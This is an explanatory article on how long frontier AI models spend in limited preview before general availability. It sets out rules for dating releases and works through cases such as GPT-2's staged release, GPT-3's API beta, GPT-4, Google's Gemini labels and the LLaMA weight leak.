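# The time between limited preview and general availability of frontier AI models

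## Limited previews and general availability

AI companies often let a small number of outsiders use a new model before releasing it to everyone, and the wait has varied widely. In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. It released the full version to the public in November, after a delay that Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) put at nine months in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 in a single day to all ChatGPT users, free and paid, and to outside developers, as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*.

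A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, as GPT-2 and GPT-5 were. During a limited preview, only selected people outside the company can use the model. General availability begins when anyone in a supported country can use it by signing up or paying, whatever label the company gives the product. The preview interval is the number of days from the first limited outside access to general availability. A same-day launch opens to everyone at once and has an interval of zero.

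### How a model reaches people

A trained model is, in practice, a large file of numbers called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. The company can publish the weights for anyone to download and run, or keep them on its own computers and give people access to the model in other ways. It can offer an API, an interface through which developers' programs send requests and receive answers, or build an app or website, such as ChatGPT, for people who write no code. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places the options on a scale of six levels, from fully closed systems that nobody outside the developer can access to fully open ones whose training data and code are also public. Greater openness makes outside research and auditing easier, but it also makes misuse harder to control.

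A company that offers a model through an API or an app keeps the weights. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) distinguishes between a model as information, which people can copy, and as a tool, which people can use. Hosting a model lets people use the tool without getting the information. A company that publishes the weights cannot reverse the decision or stop the first recipients from sharing the file. Withholding only part of a model works poorly. Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to make it produce text. This left the chatbot unusable for most people but fully available to anyone who found substitute code online.

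OpenAI faced the same constraint in August 2025, when it published the weights of its two gpt-oss models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could retrain the models to get around their refusals, and that OpenAI would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. Before the release, OpenAI therefore trained versions of the larger model for biological and cyber misuse, tested them, and concluded that they stayed below its threshold for high capability in both areas.

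A company that hosts its model can correct mistakes after release more easily than one that publishes the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says that a host can still monitor, limit or revoke use, and can update or discontinue the model. It can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing the publication of weights as irreversible, while the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to every user. Hosts do use these powers; for example, Google's list of its Gemini models marks Gemini 3 Pro Preview as shut down.

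Hosting doesn't affect text or images that users have already produced, though, and it only works while the model's weights stay private. Stability AI, a British company, first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights afterwards. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days later.

A company that hosts a model can gradually give more people access to it, and can stop admitting people if something goes wrong. But a company that publishes weights can only choose what to publish next, which is why OpenAI staged GPT-2 by size, releasing the smallest version first.

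### The steps from staff to public

A hosted model can go through up to six steps: staff use, hired testers, trusted testers, a waitlist, an open beta and general availability. This order is typical, but companies skip, merge and rename steps.

The first users of a new model are the company's own employees, whose access it can cut off at any time. They find out how the model behaves in real work, which can differ from how it behaves in tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a new model revealed faults that the company's tests had missed. The company then paused access, added safeguards and let staff back in.

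**Hired testers.** The company next hires specialists to search systematically for weaknesses in the model and ways to misuse it, which is usually called red-teaming. Only these testers and the company's staff can use the model at this stage. What the company learns depends heavily on what it asks the testers to look for. A biologist can find out whether the model helps with dangerous biology, but will probably never notice that it gives bad tax advice. The timing of this step is also changing. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that outside groups would assess its models during training as well as just before launch. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company named no partner and set no terms of access.

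**Trusted testers** are outside people or organisations that the company picks to use a model early. A limited preview in the ordinary sense starts at this stage, because people begin to use the model for their own purposes. In February 2023, Google's chief executive announced in *An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023) that trusted testers would get the chatbot Bard before the public. Google wanted their feedback to add to its internal checks of quality and safety, according to Bloomberg News' *Google releases ChatGPT rival AI 'Bard' to early testers* (2023).

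Access to a limited preview can be tightly restricted. In June 2026, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the US government's request, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). According to OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, only invited organisations with an OpenAI account representative could take part. There was no public waitlist, and a paid ChatGPT plan did not give access. Access to the API and to Codex, OpenAI's coding product, was approved separately.

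*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raises the concern that testers hand-picked by a company might lose their early access if they publish unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets access, which would also reveal a wider range of uses than testers chosen by the company.

With a **waitlist**, anyone may apply, and the company admits applicants at its own pace. In 2022, OpenAI planned to admit up to 1,000 people a week to its image generator DALL·E 2 while it improved its safety system, and hoped to speed up as its confidence grew, according to the company's Joanne Jang. Google moved Bard to a waitlist in March 2023, starting with applicants in the United States and the United Kingdom, and would not say how many people it would admit, according to Fortune (2023).

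In a limited preview, people outside the company start using its model in ways it did not plan for. OpenAI opened GPT-3, a text model, to developers as a private beta in 2020. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI had prepared mainly for dangers such as political disinformation. It then stopped hundreds of actors who were misusing the model in a much wider range of ways, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of generated text to hinder long misleading articles, but a pilot study showed that the cap had little effect on how often users broke the rules. A company can also use a waitlist to learn whether it can police its users as their number grows. OpenAI ended the waitlist for its API once it trusted its ability to detect misuse and respond to it.

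In an **open beta**, anyone can sign up, but the company still calls the product unfinished and may change it at short notice. DALL·E 2 reached this stage in September 2022. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reported that more than 1.5 million people were then making over 2 million images a day. At that volume, a company can see whether its filters and computers can handle ordinary public use.

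Labels such as "beta" do not reliably show who can use a model. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* dates the product's beta to July 2022, two months before the waitlist ended, so at first not everybody could join the beta. Developers may use Google's Gemini "preview" models in finished products, usually for a fee and sometimes with tighter limits on how many requests they can send. Google's "experimental" models have been open to all users of its API. The interval is therefore measured by who has access, and an open beta already meets the definition of general availability.

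When a company makes **general availability** a separate step, it drops the warnings and vouches for the product. Everyone in a supported country can then use the model, and the company learns about faults too rare to show up in a small group. If one user in 100,000 runs into a particular fault, a preview with 1,000 users has about a 1% chance of revealing it. A launch with a million users will almost certainly reveal it, since about ten of them can be expected to run into it.

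### Why companies stage releases

Companies release models in stages for safety, because with few users they can find and fix harms while the damage is still small. Another reason is that computing capacity is scarce, and each user they admit takes up machines that someone else could use. Companies also stage releases to build demand, since a product people have heard about but cannot yet use attracts attention.

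There are examples of each. On safety, OpenAI reported that before the DALL·E 2 beta it had made its content filters more accurate and begun rejecting uploads of realistic faces, partly because of what it had learned from the restricted research preview. On computing capacity, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models in September 2026 to people who had actively used them before, saying it needed to maintain capacity. These were old models, but the same shortage can delay the wider release of a new one. On publicity, Google has said openly in its developer documentation that it releases experimental models to gather feedback, get updates out quickly and "highlight the pace of innovation happening at Google".

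Early users can also help market a model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025), published on launch day, included praise from an executive at the drug company Amgen, who cited the company's internal evaluation of the model. So at least one customer had tested GPT-5 before the public could use it, even though the launch itself took a day.

Governments have recently given companies another reason to release models in stages. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists phased access among the safety measures developers must consider, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. A company following that example would start with registered API users and widen access once monitoring had gone well. OpenAI went further in the GPT-5.6 preview by sharing the names of participating organisations with the US government.

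### Why the length matters

A limited preview gives a company time to find faults before most people are exposed to them. At 1,000 admissions a week, a fault in DALL·E 2 that took ten weeks to surface would have reached about 10,000 people from the waitlist, plus the earlier testers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, nearly 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week, so even a fault fixed within hours could have reached far more than 10,000 people.

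People outside the company can also use the time before general availability. Solaiman and colleagues hoped that staging GPT-2's release would give researchers a chance to reduce the risk of misuse and the public time to get used to trusting a little less of what they read. Solaiman found no standard time frame for staged releases, but estimated that substantial research into a system's effects on society generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years. An interval of a few days is too short for such research.

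The preview interval measures how long a company could watch a limited group of outsiders use a model before everyone else got access. A company that stages a release because it has run out of chips may learn very little about safety, even over a long interval. A model may also spend months with staff and hired testers and then open to everyone on a single day. The preview interval does not include that earlier work, which takes place in the testing window, the time testers have with a model before its first release to users.

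The other use for these lengths is forecasting. A business planning a product around a new model, or a security team that expects attackers to get hold of it, wants to know when the preview will end, but companies seldom say. Pichai promised Bard to the public "in the coming weeks", and OpenAI planned to widen access to GPT-5.6 "as soon as possible" but announced no date. Outsiders therefore look at how long earlier previews lasted, which requires a consistent rule for when each one began and ended.

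## Deciding when the interval starts and ends

How long the public waited for OpenAI's GPT-4 depends on which dates one compares. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022, began selling access to it through ChatGPT on 14 March 2023, and announced "general availability" for developers on 6 July 2023. The wait was anything from zero days to about eleven months. Comparing GPT-4 with other models only makes sense if the wait is measured between the same two events for each model.

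### The possible dates

Six events in the history of a release could start or end the count:

- The company finishes training the model.
- The first outside tester gets access.
- The company announces the model.
- The first limited users get access.
- Anyone can get access by signing up or paying.
- The company declares the model "generally available".

The preview interval starts when a limited group of users first gets access and ends when open sign-up or purchase begins. Trusted testers and people admitted from a waitlist count as users, but hired testers do not. Sign-up is open once a new user can get access without an invitation or application review.

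The interval starts only with a preview that the public knew about at the time. Companies sometimes give customers a model privately before launch, as OpenAI evidently did when it gave Amgen access to GPT-5, and the public finds out later or never. The date of such access is seldom known, and counting it whenever a company mentioned it would make companies that disclose more look slower. An interval of zero means that the company ran no public preview, though some outsiders may still have used the model earlier.

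Someone who wants to know how long a company had to test a model would count from the end of training instead. Companies seldom publish that date, though, and training often has no clear end. Developers usually train a model to predict text first and then adjust its behaviour using feedback from people, and they may keep adjusting it until shortly before launch. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* gives August 2022 as the end of training, but it distinguishes an early version of GPT-4 from the safer one that subscribers got in March 2023.

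The date the first outside tester gets access is when someone outside the company could first notice a fault or leak the model. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, but it did not say when the first of them got access. Also, because a single tester is enough to start the interval, a company that let in one professor six months early would look as cautious as one that let in thousands of ordinary users.

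The announcement date is the easiest to find, and it is when the public starts waiting. But companies choose it with publicity in mind, and they can announce a model months before any outsider is allowed to use it. During those months, the company learns nothing about how outsiders use the model.

The official label matters most to businesses, because it comes with promises. Google tells developers that its stable models usually don't change, while its experimental models may be withdrawn and aren't guaranteed to become stable. A bank that plans to run a service on a model for two years may reasonably ignore everything before the stable version. But the label is hard to use for comparisons, because companies attach it to very different conditions of access.

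### GPT-4 under each rule

At launch, OpenAI offered GPT-4 in two ways, one of which was ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of ChatGPT. Subscribers could use the model immediately, on 14 March 2023 (Capelouto, 2023, *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*). OpenAI capped each subscriber's use because it expected to be "severely capacity constrained". The cap limited use but not who had access, so by the rule GPT-4's interval is zero.

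Developers who wanted GPT-4 through the API had to join a waitlist. OpenAI invited some of them on the first day and planned to admit more as its computing capacity allowed. It gave priority to people who contributed tests for evaluating its models.

On 6 July, OpenAI opened the API to every existing developer with a history of successful payments. ITPro's *GPT-4 API is now generally available to paying customers* (2023) confirms the date. OpenAI called this general availability, although developers who had never paid it still couldn't get access. It planned to admit new developers by the end of the month. In November it wrote that it had made GPT-4 "generally available to all developers in July", which suggests it kept to the plan. The API therefore took 114 days to open to existing paying customers and up to 139 days to open to everyone.

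| Count from | Count to | Days |
|---|---|---|
| End of training, August 2022 | Sale through ChatGPT Plus, 14 March 2023 | 195 to 225 |
| First outside tester, August 2022 or later | Sale through ChatGPT Plus | 225 at most |
| Announcement, 14 March 2023 | Sale through ChatGPT Plus | 0 |
| First limited users in a public preview, 14 March 2023 (the rule) | Sale through ChatGPT Plus | 0 |
| Start of the API waitlist, 14 March 2023 | Existing paying developers, and official label, 6 July 2023 | 114 |
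| Start of the API waitlist | New developers, by 31 July 2023 | 139 at most |
| End of training | Official label | 309 to 339 |

Some rows give a range because OpenAI named only the month in which training ended.

GPT-4's interval is arguably longer than zero. On launch day, Microsoft revealed that its new Bing chatbot had been running on an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks, as GeekWire reported. Bing was in preview at the time, and Fortune (2023) reported its opening to everyone only on 16 March. So a limited group of outsiders had been using GPT-4 since about 7 February, 35 days before OpenAI sold it to anyone.

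Many people had guessed which model Bing used, but neither company had confirmed it, so under the rule the Bing preview doesn't start the count. For measuring how much experience OpenAI and Microsoft had with real users before the launch, 35 days is the better figure. An average that counts GPT-4 as zero days should also be calculated with 35, to see whether this choice changes the result.

### Labels that don't match access

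In November 2023, OpenAI launched GPT-4 Turbo as a "preview" because it planned to replace that version with a stable one within weeks. All paying developers could use the model immediately, so its interval is zero. ChatGPT's interval is also zero, because OpenAI let anyone sign up even though it called the product a "research preview".

In July, OpenAI required developers to have a history of payments, which excluded newcomers. By November, a newcomer could become a "paying developer" just by starting to pay.

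Microsoft's label was misleading in the other direction. In January 2023 it declared its Azure OpenAI Service, which offers OpenAI's models to businesses through Microsoft's cloud, generally available, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft makes Azure OpenAI Service generally available* (2023). But Microsoft's announcement said that more businesses could now "apply for access", and developers had to describe their intended use before Microsoft let them in. Microsoft had introduced the service in November 2021, so the preview lasted about 14 months if it ended when the label changed, but it hadn't ended if general availability means access without approval.

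Microsoft used "general availability" in a sense common in the software business, to mean that customers could rely on the service for serious work. It kept the application process as a precaution against misuse. The service offers several models, each with its own dates. Anyone had been able to use one of them, DALL·E 2, through OpenAI since September 2022, so Microsoft's application process doesn't lengthen DALL·E 2's interval.

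Google's labels can add months to an interval. On 25 March 2025, Google released an "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in AI Studio, its website for developers, and to Gemini Advanced subscribers (Kavukcuoglu, 2025, *Gemini 2.5*). Google's experimental models were open to all users of its API, so the interval is zero. Going by the labels, it would be 84 days, because Google's release notes list a paid "preview" on 4 April and a stable version on 17 June.

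The stable version released on 17 June had "no changes from the 06-05 preview", according to *Gemini 2.5*, a separate post announcing the stable release (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2025). Google had updated the model on 6 May and 5 June, so one could argue that the June model was a different one from the March model. Even then, the June model was labelled a preview for only 12 days, and developers could use it throughout.

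Google never officially labelled Gemini 3 Pro generally available. It released the model as a "preview" on 18 November 2025 and began adding it to the Gemini app, Google Search and its developer tools the same day, according to Axios' *Google rolls out Gemini 3 Pro to power search and app* (2025). Developers could pay $2 per million input tokens (words or parts of words). They could also use the model for free, within limits, in AI Studio, according to Kilpatrick's *Start building with Gemini 3* (2025).

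Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro on 9 March 2026, 111 days after releasing it, and redirected requests to a preview of its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. A count based on the preview label would treat the interval as never having ended, although Gemini 3 Pro had been on sale since its first day. The label was still useful to developers as a sign that the model could be withdrawn at short notice, since Google announced the shutdown in its release notes only 11 days in advance.

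Measuring by label can even show a trend where none exists. Google released Gemini 4 Argon directly as "generally available" in October 2026, so the wait measured by label fell from 84 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro to zero. But developers could use each model on the day Google first released it to them, so the wait is zero for both under the access rule.

### When a leak ends the preview

LLaMA, Meta's first Llama model, is harder to date because its restricted period ended without a decision by Meta. When Meta announced the model on 24 February 2023, it offered the weights only to researchers and people at certain organisations. It decided on each application separately, and the licence ruled out commercial use. Meta nevertheless wrote in *Introducing LLaMA* that it was "publicly releasing" the model.

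On 3 March, someone uploaded the weights to the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Copies soon spread through file-sharing networks, as CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported. Meta had controlled access to the model for seven days before the leak.

Whether general availability began on that day is debatable. Nobody could sign up or pay for Llama, and running it took some technical skill. A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that the model was "not accessible to all" and defended the approval process. But US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta that the full model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023). Chris Meserole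 of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought the outcome was worse than either openness or secrecy. He told CyberScoop that the general public still had little access, but any malicious person who wanted the model could get it.

From 3 March, Meta could no longer keep Llama 1 to a limited group, so the model's interval is seven days, with a note that a leak ended it. The case shows only that Meta restricted the model for at least seven days. A calculation of how quickly companies choose to make their models generally available should therefore treat this as an open interval, one that had not ended when the data stopped.

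Hawley and Blumenthal argued that Meta should have known the model would spread, because its protections seemed minimal. They may be right, but Meta still didn't choose when its model became openly available.

### Several channels and later features

GPT-4 reached ChatGPT subscribers months before it reached all developers, and many other models are also released through more than one channel. The interval ends when the first channel opens to anyone, because from that day the public can run into the model's faults or misuse it, even if another channel stays closed. If the interval ended with the last channel instead, a company that added a new one two years later would lengthen an interval that had already ended.

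One channel can't always replace another. A business that wanted to build GPT-4 into its own product had to wait for the API, because a ChatGPT subscription was little help. The record should therefore include the API's interval of 114 to 139 days as well as the model's interval of zero days. A forecast for such a business should use API intervals for every model it compares.

Making a model available in a new country, like adding a new channel, doesn't change the date when it first became generally available. For example, Google's models kept their original dates when Google made AI Studio and the Gemini API available in Kosovo, Greenland and the Faroe Islands in February 2025. The interval also doesn't reopen if a company later restricts an old model, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 in September 2026.

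Companies also hold back single features of an otherwise available model. OpenAI announced at GPT-4's launch that the model could interpret images, but at first gave only one partner access to this feature. It also gave developers separate access to a version that could take in about 50 pages of text at once. Google gave Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for harder reasoning, to safety testers before subscribers, according to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini 3 model arrives in AI Mode and the Gemini app*. Each feature gets its own start and end dates, which don't change the model's interval.

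For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the end date depends on whether the interval is measured for the model or for one of its features. On 14 May 2024, Google opened a waitlist for a version of the model that could take in two million tokens at once. It declared that feature generally available on 27 June, 44 days later, but the model itself had been generally available since 23 May. Anyone who confused the two would conclude that Gemini 1.5 Pro was still in limited preview a month after its general release.

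It isn't always obvious whether something is a feature or a model. OpenAI gave the version of GPT-4 Turbo that could interpret images its own model name but planned to merge it into the main model, so it counts as a feature. A new model that its developer doesn't plan to merge into another, such as GPT-4 Turbo itself, gets its own interval.

### Dating a new launch

Companies often write "today" in launch posts without giving a date, and they sometimes edit the posts later. Dated release notes are a better source, and news reports can confirm them. A date in a model's name, such as 14 March in "gpt-4-0314", is a useful clue, but it may be the date of the version rather than of its release. For example, Google released "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25" on 4 April.

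With the sources at hand, dating a launch takes five steps:

1. Write down the exact name of the model, and set aside any features that the company is releasing separately.
2. Find the first day on which outsiders could use the model for their own purposes, in a preview that the public knew about.
3. Find the first day on which a newcomer could sign up or pay and start using it. Ignore the label and read the conditions. If people must apply, wait for an invitation or already be customers, access is still limited.
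4. Count the days between the two dates. If the model isn't open yet, record an open interval and the date of the check.
5. Note separately when other channels opened, when the company applied its official label, whether private use came to light later, and whether a leak ended the preview.

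## Staged releases of GPT-2, GPT-3 and DALL·E 2, 2019–2022

Counted in this way, the main previews of 2019 to 2022 lasted between about six months and almost a year and a half.

| Model or product | Limited preview began | Open to everyone | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | 264 |
| GPT-3 | 11 June 2020 | 18 November 2021 | 525 |
| GitHub Copilot | 29 June 2021 | 21 June 2022 | 357 |
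| DALL·E 2 | 6 April 2022 | 28 September 2022 | 175 |

OpenAI trained GPT-2, GPT-3, DALL·E 2 and the model behind Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. The long waits in these years are therefore only weak evidence of how other developers behaved.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue almost any opening for several paragraphs. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it produced reasonable text about half the time on subjects that came up often in its training text, such as Brexit, but did worse on technical subjects. It also made factual errors, sometimes describing fires burning under water. OpenAI still feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

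OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest. The larger versions, which had more parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights), wrote more coherent text. OpenAI published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (124M), on 14 February 2019. It published the 355M version in May, the 774M version in August and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November. OpenAI's first posts call the three smaller models 117M, 345M and 762M.

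When OpenAI published the small GPT-2 model in February 2019, it had no schedule for releasing the rest. It promised to discuss its strategy again in six months, called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It adopted the staged plan only in May. In August, OpenAI expected to release the full model "in a few months", but said that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774M model could change this. Outsiders could not have predicted the 264 days between the first release and the full one, and OpenAI probably could not have either.

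The figure also depends on counting the preview from the announcement on 14 February. According to the digital-rights group EFF, OpenAI had already given a few journalists the full model by then. If that access was too limited to count as a preview, the interval could instead start in May, when OpenAI said it was sharing the two largest versions with partners in AI and security research. It would then be 158 to 188 days, depending on the day in May.

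### Research between the stages

OpenAI left roughly three months for research between releases of GPT-2 models. Before releasing the 355M model in May 2019, it considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others would build something similar, and what experts thought about misuse that nobody could observe directly. It judged the 355M model riskier than the smallest model but much less risky than the full one. It also believed that many other groups could already train an equally good model.

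In May OpenAI also published text generated by all four sizes of the model, with about 250,000 samples for each model and setting. Researchers could use these samples to build detectors of machine-written text without access to the larger models.

By August, OpenAI had four research partners. Cornell University studied how easily GPT-2's text fooled readers, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how terrorists and extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin examined whether people could still detect GPT-2's text after the model had been fine-tuned (trained further on a particular kind of writing). OpenAI also published its legal agreement for sharing models so that other organisations could copy it. The agreement ruled out commercial use.

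The partners were not fully independent of OpenAI. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), the journal version of the Cornell research, discloses that OpenAI provided early access under a non-disclosure agreement and that one of the three authors worked there. However, Sarah Kreps paid for the research from personal research funds, and the authors published their data and code.

Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed text written by GPT-2. They first described their work in *Foreign Affairs*, in an article that Al Majalla reprinted as *Not Your Father's Bots*. They had GPT-2 write 20 continuations of the first two paragraphs of a New York Times story about the seizure of a North Korean ship, then picked the three most convincing. Each of 500 people read the opening paragraphs, followed by either one of these three texts or the rest of the real story.

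The most successful fake article was credible to 72% of its readers, compared with 83% for the real article. The least successful of the three fakes convinced 58% of its readers. About a quarter of those who read the real article said they would share it on social media, and the rate for the least credible fake was not statistically different.

OpenAI cited the 72% figure as a reason for caution about releasing language models. But it was the highest score among three texts that people had selected from 20, so it doesn't describe typical GPT-2 output. Kreps and McCain defended the selection, arguing that a real disinformation campaign would also discard nonsensical output.

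A bigger problem is that the study used the version of GPT-2 that was already public. Its result was therefore good evidence that OpenAI had already released something a propagandist could use. But OpenAI had to judge how much more harm the withheld versions would do, and the study provided no evidence about that.

A later Cornell survey compared the model sizes. OpenAI reported in November that people gave text from the 355M model an average credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, text from the 774M model 6.72, and text from the full model, which was twice as large as the 774M, 6.91. OpenAI said the small increase between the 774M and full models made it more inclined to release the full model. *All the News That’s Fit to Fabricate*, the Cornell researchers' summary for the American Political Science Association, reported that readers found text from the weakest of three models much less credible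 than the Times, but rated text from the medium and large models as equally credible, and in one case more so.

By this measure, the largest一version of GPT-2 that OpenAI released by August had most of the full model's persuasiveness. But the survey measured only credibility. A larger model might have needed less human selection of its output, which would have made a campaign cheaper without making its best articles more convincing.

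In August 2019, OpenAI estimated that automatic detectors of GPT-2 text had an accuracy in the low to mid-90% range and that a usable system would need 99.9% to 99.99%. By November, its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output.

A detector that is 95% accurate can still be wrong about most of the articles it flags when most of the articles it checks are genuine. For example, if 100 out of 10,000 articles are machine-generated and accuracy is 95% for both kinds, the detector flags 95 machine-generated articles and 495 genuine ones, so more than four in five of the flagged articles are genuine. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag practically all the machine-generated articles and about ten genuine ones. OpenAI concluded that detectors had to be combined with human judgement and with information about where a text came from.

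Fine-tuning made detection harder still. OpenAI published its detector anyway, to help researchers, while acknowledging that adversaries could use it to practise evasion.

To test whether extremists could use GPT-2, the Middlebury researchers fine-tuned it on text from four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could write propaganda for each. Detectors performed poorly on this text, but the researchers found that detector results could still give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was using a machine to write it.

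This showed that misuse was possible, but in November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence" of it. OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. This is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI could not monitor people who had downloaded the model and acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

### Replication and the final release

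OpenAI could limit how people used GPT-2 only while nobody else had a similar model. By August 2019, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It found these conversations awkward because they involved other organisations' secret systems and it often wasn't clear whom to contact. The chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was withholding.

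Some developers of similar models also limited their releases. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of GROVER, a model that wrote fake news. The Israeli company AI21 Labs released only a 345M-parameter version of its text generator, noting that this matched the size of the public versions of GPT-2 and GROVER. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, limited the release of a chatbot based on GPT-2. The legal publication Lawfare credited OpenAI with influencing other developers' decisions.

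Individual researchers were less predictable. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced on Twitter that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI. He changed his mind after talking with OpenAI and others, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate of Brown University, did produce an open-source version. Persuasion worked with Leahy, but a policy that depends on every such researcher backing down won't hold for long.

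Developers had released larger models by November, so withholding GPT-2 protected very little. OpenAI still kept to its schedule and released the full version last, because it wanted to provide "a test case of a full staged release process" for developers of more powerful models. Researchers could also use the published weights to study how to detect generated text.

Cohen thought that OpenAI should have published the larger GPT-2 models sooner. He told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding GPT-2 did more to slow work on countermeasures than to slow replication, because large language models were the best tools for recognising their own output. OpenAI's results partly support this, since detectors trained on text from larger models were more accurate and robust. But OpenAI had been giving researchers text from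 all four model sizes since May, so they could do at least part of this work without the weights.

### The charge that GPT-2 was a publicity stunt

The day after the announcement, Howard reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that many academics who worked on language thought OpenAI had no reason to keep GPT-2 secret except to attract media attention. They also considered the model nothing special, and Howard partly agreed because it was mainly a larger version of an existing design. François Chollet, founder of the Keras software library, was among those who called the decision to keep the model secret a fear-mongering PR tactic, according to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI’s controversial model is a potential threat to society*.

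The best evidence for the charge is that OpenAI let journalists try the full model while other researchers couldn't check its results. The coverage included the headline "Brace for the robot apocalypse". A company that only wanted to avoid spreading a dangerous capability could have said much less about it.

OpenAI replied that the field needed practice. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that the AI community would one day need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed. This explains why a company might stage the release of a model that wasn't very dangerous, but not why reporters needed to see the model first.

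People outside OpenAI often had mixed views of GPT-2's staged release. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it was not particularly useful for GPT-2, which was easy to replicate, but might be useful as a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the attempt at a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, of which OpenAI was a member, called it "a useful experiment". CSET found that machine-learning researchers were often critical, while people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt, even if they did not think GPT-2 especially risky.

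The theory that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for publicity fits its February 2019 announcement better than its actions during the rest of the year. OpenAI later found partners, published data and reported results that weakened its own case for withholding the model, such as the small difference between the two largest versions. It had little reason to do this if it only wanted publicity, which it had already received. But OpenAI could have wanted both publicity and an experiment in staged release, and nothing it did in 2019 rules that out.

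### GPT-3 behind an API

OpenAI restricted access to GPT-3 rather than releasing it in stages by model size. It described the model in a research paper in May 2020 but did not release the weights. On 11 June it opened an API "in a private beta rather than general availability", explaining that it could not anticipate everything people would do with the technology (OpenAI, 2020). Developers sent the model text and received a continuation, which they could steer by including a few examples of what they wanted.

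11 June is still a sound start date for the preview, although users gained access at different times. Companies such as Reddit and the study-aid maker Quizlet had tried the API before the launch, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*. Other applicants had to wait. That summer, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* reported that OpenAI had only begun to admit selected people the week before the article appeared. By late September, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications (OpenAI, 2020).

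OpenAI gave up control of each GPT-2 model when it published the weights. It released GPT-3 through an API instead, partly to keep that control. It also expected the API to help pay for its research, and it argued that GPT-3 was so large that few organisations could afford to run it. Because the decision served both safety and revenue, it is hard to infer OpenAI's motive from the decision alone.

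Developers in the beta still needed OpenAI's approval before launching a product. OpenAI reviewed each proposed application, asking who would use it, how risky it was and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. It was most wary of applications that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. Developers could make approval more likely by, for example, having a person check the output or limiting its length or subject.

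Some researchers were uneasy that companies could use GPT-3 commercially while it was still being tested for bias. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) described how the model disproportionately associated Muslims with violence. OpenAI's Sandhini Agarwal acknowledged to Vox in 2021 that the company had so far run the testing and the commercial release in parallel, and that "maybe that should change for future models".

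On 18 November 2021, OpenAI removed the waitlist, 525 days after the launch. Any developer in a supported country could now sign up and start experimenting. OpenAI (2021) said that progress with safeguards had made this possible, and listed several:

- new "Instruct" models, which followed instructions better than the original GPT-3
- separate tools for answering questions more truthfully
- a free filter that developers could use to catch abusive content
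- review of applications before they went live
- monitoring for misuse

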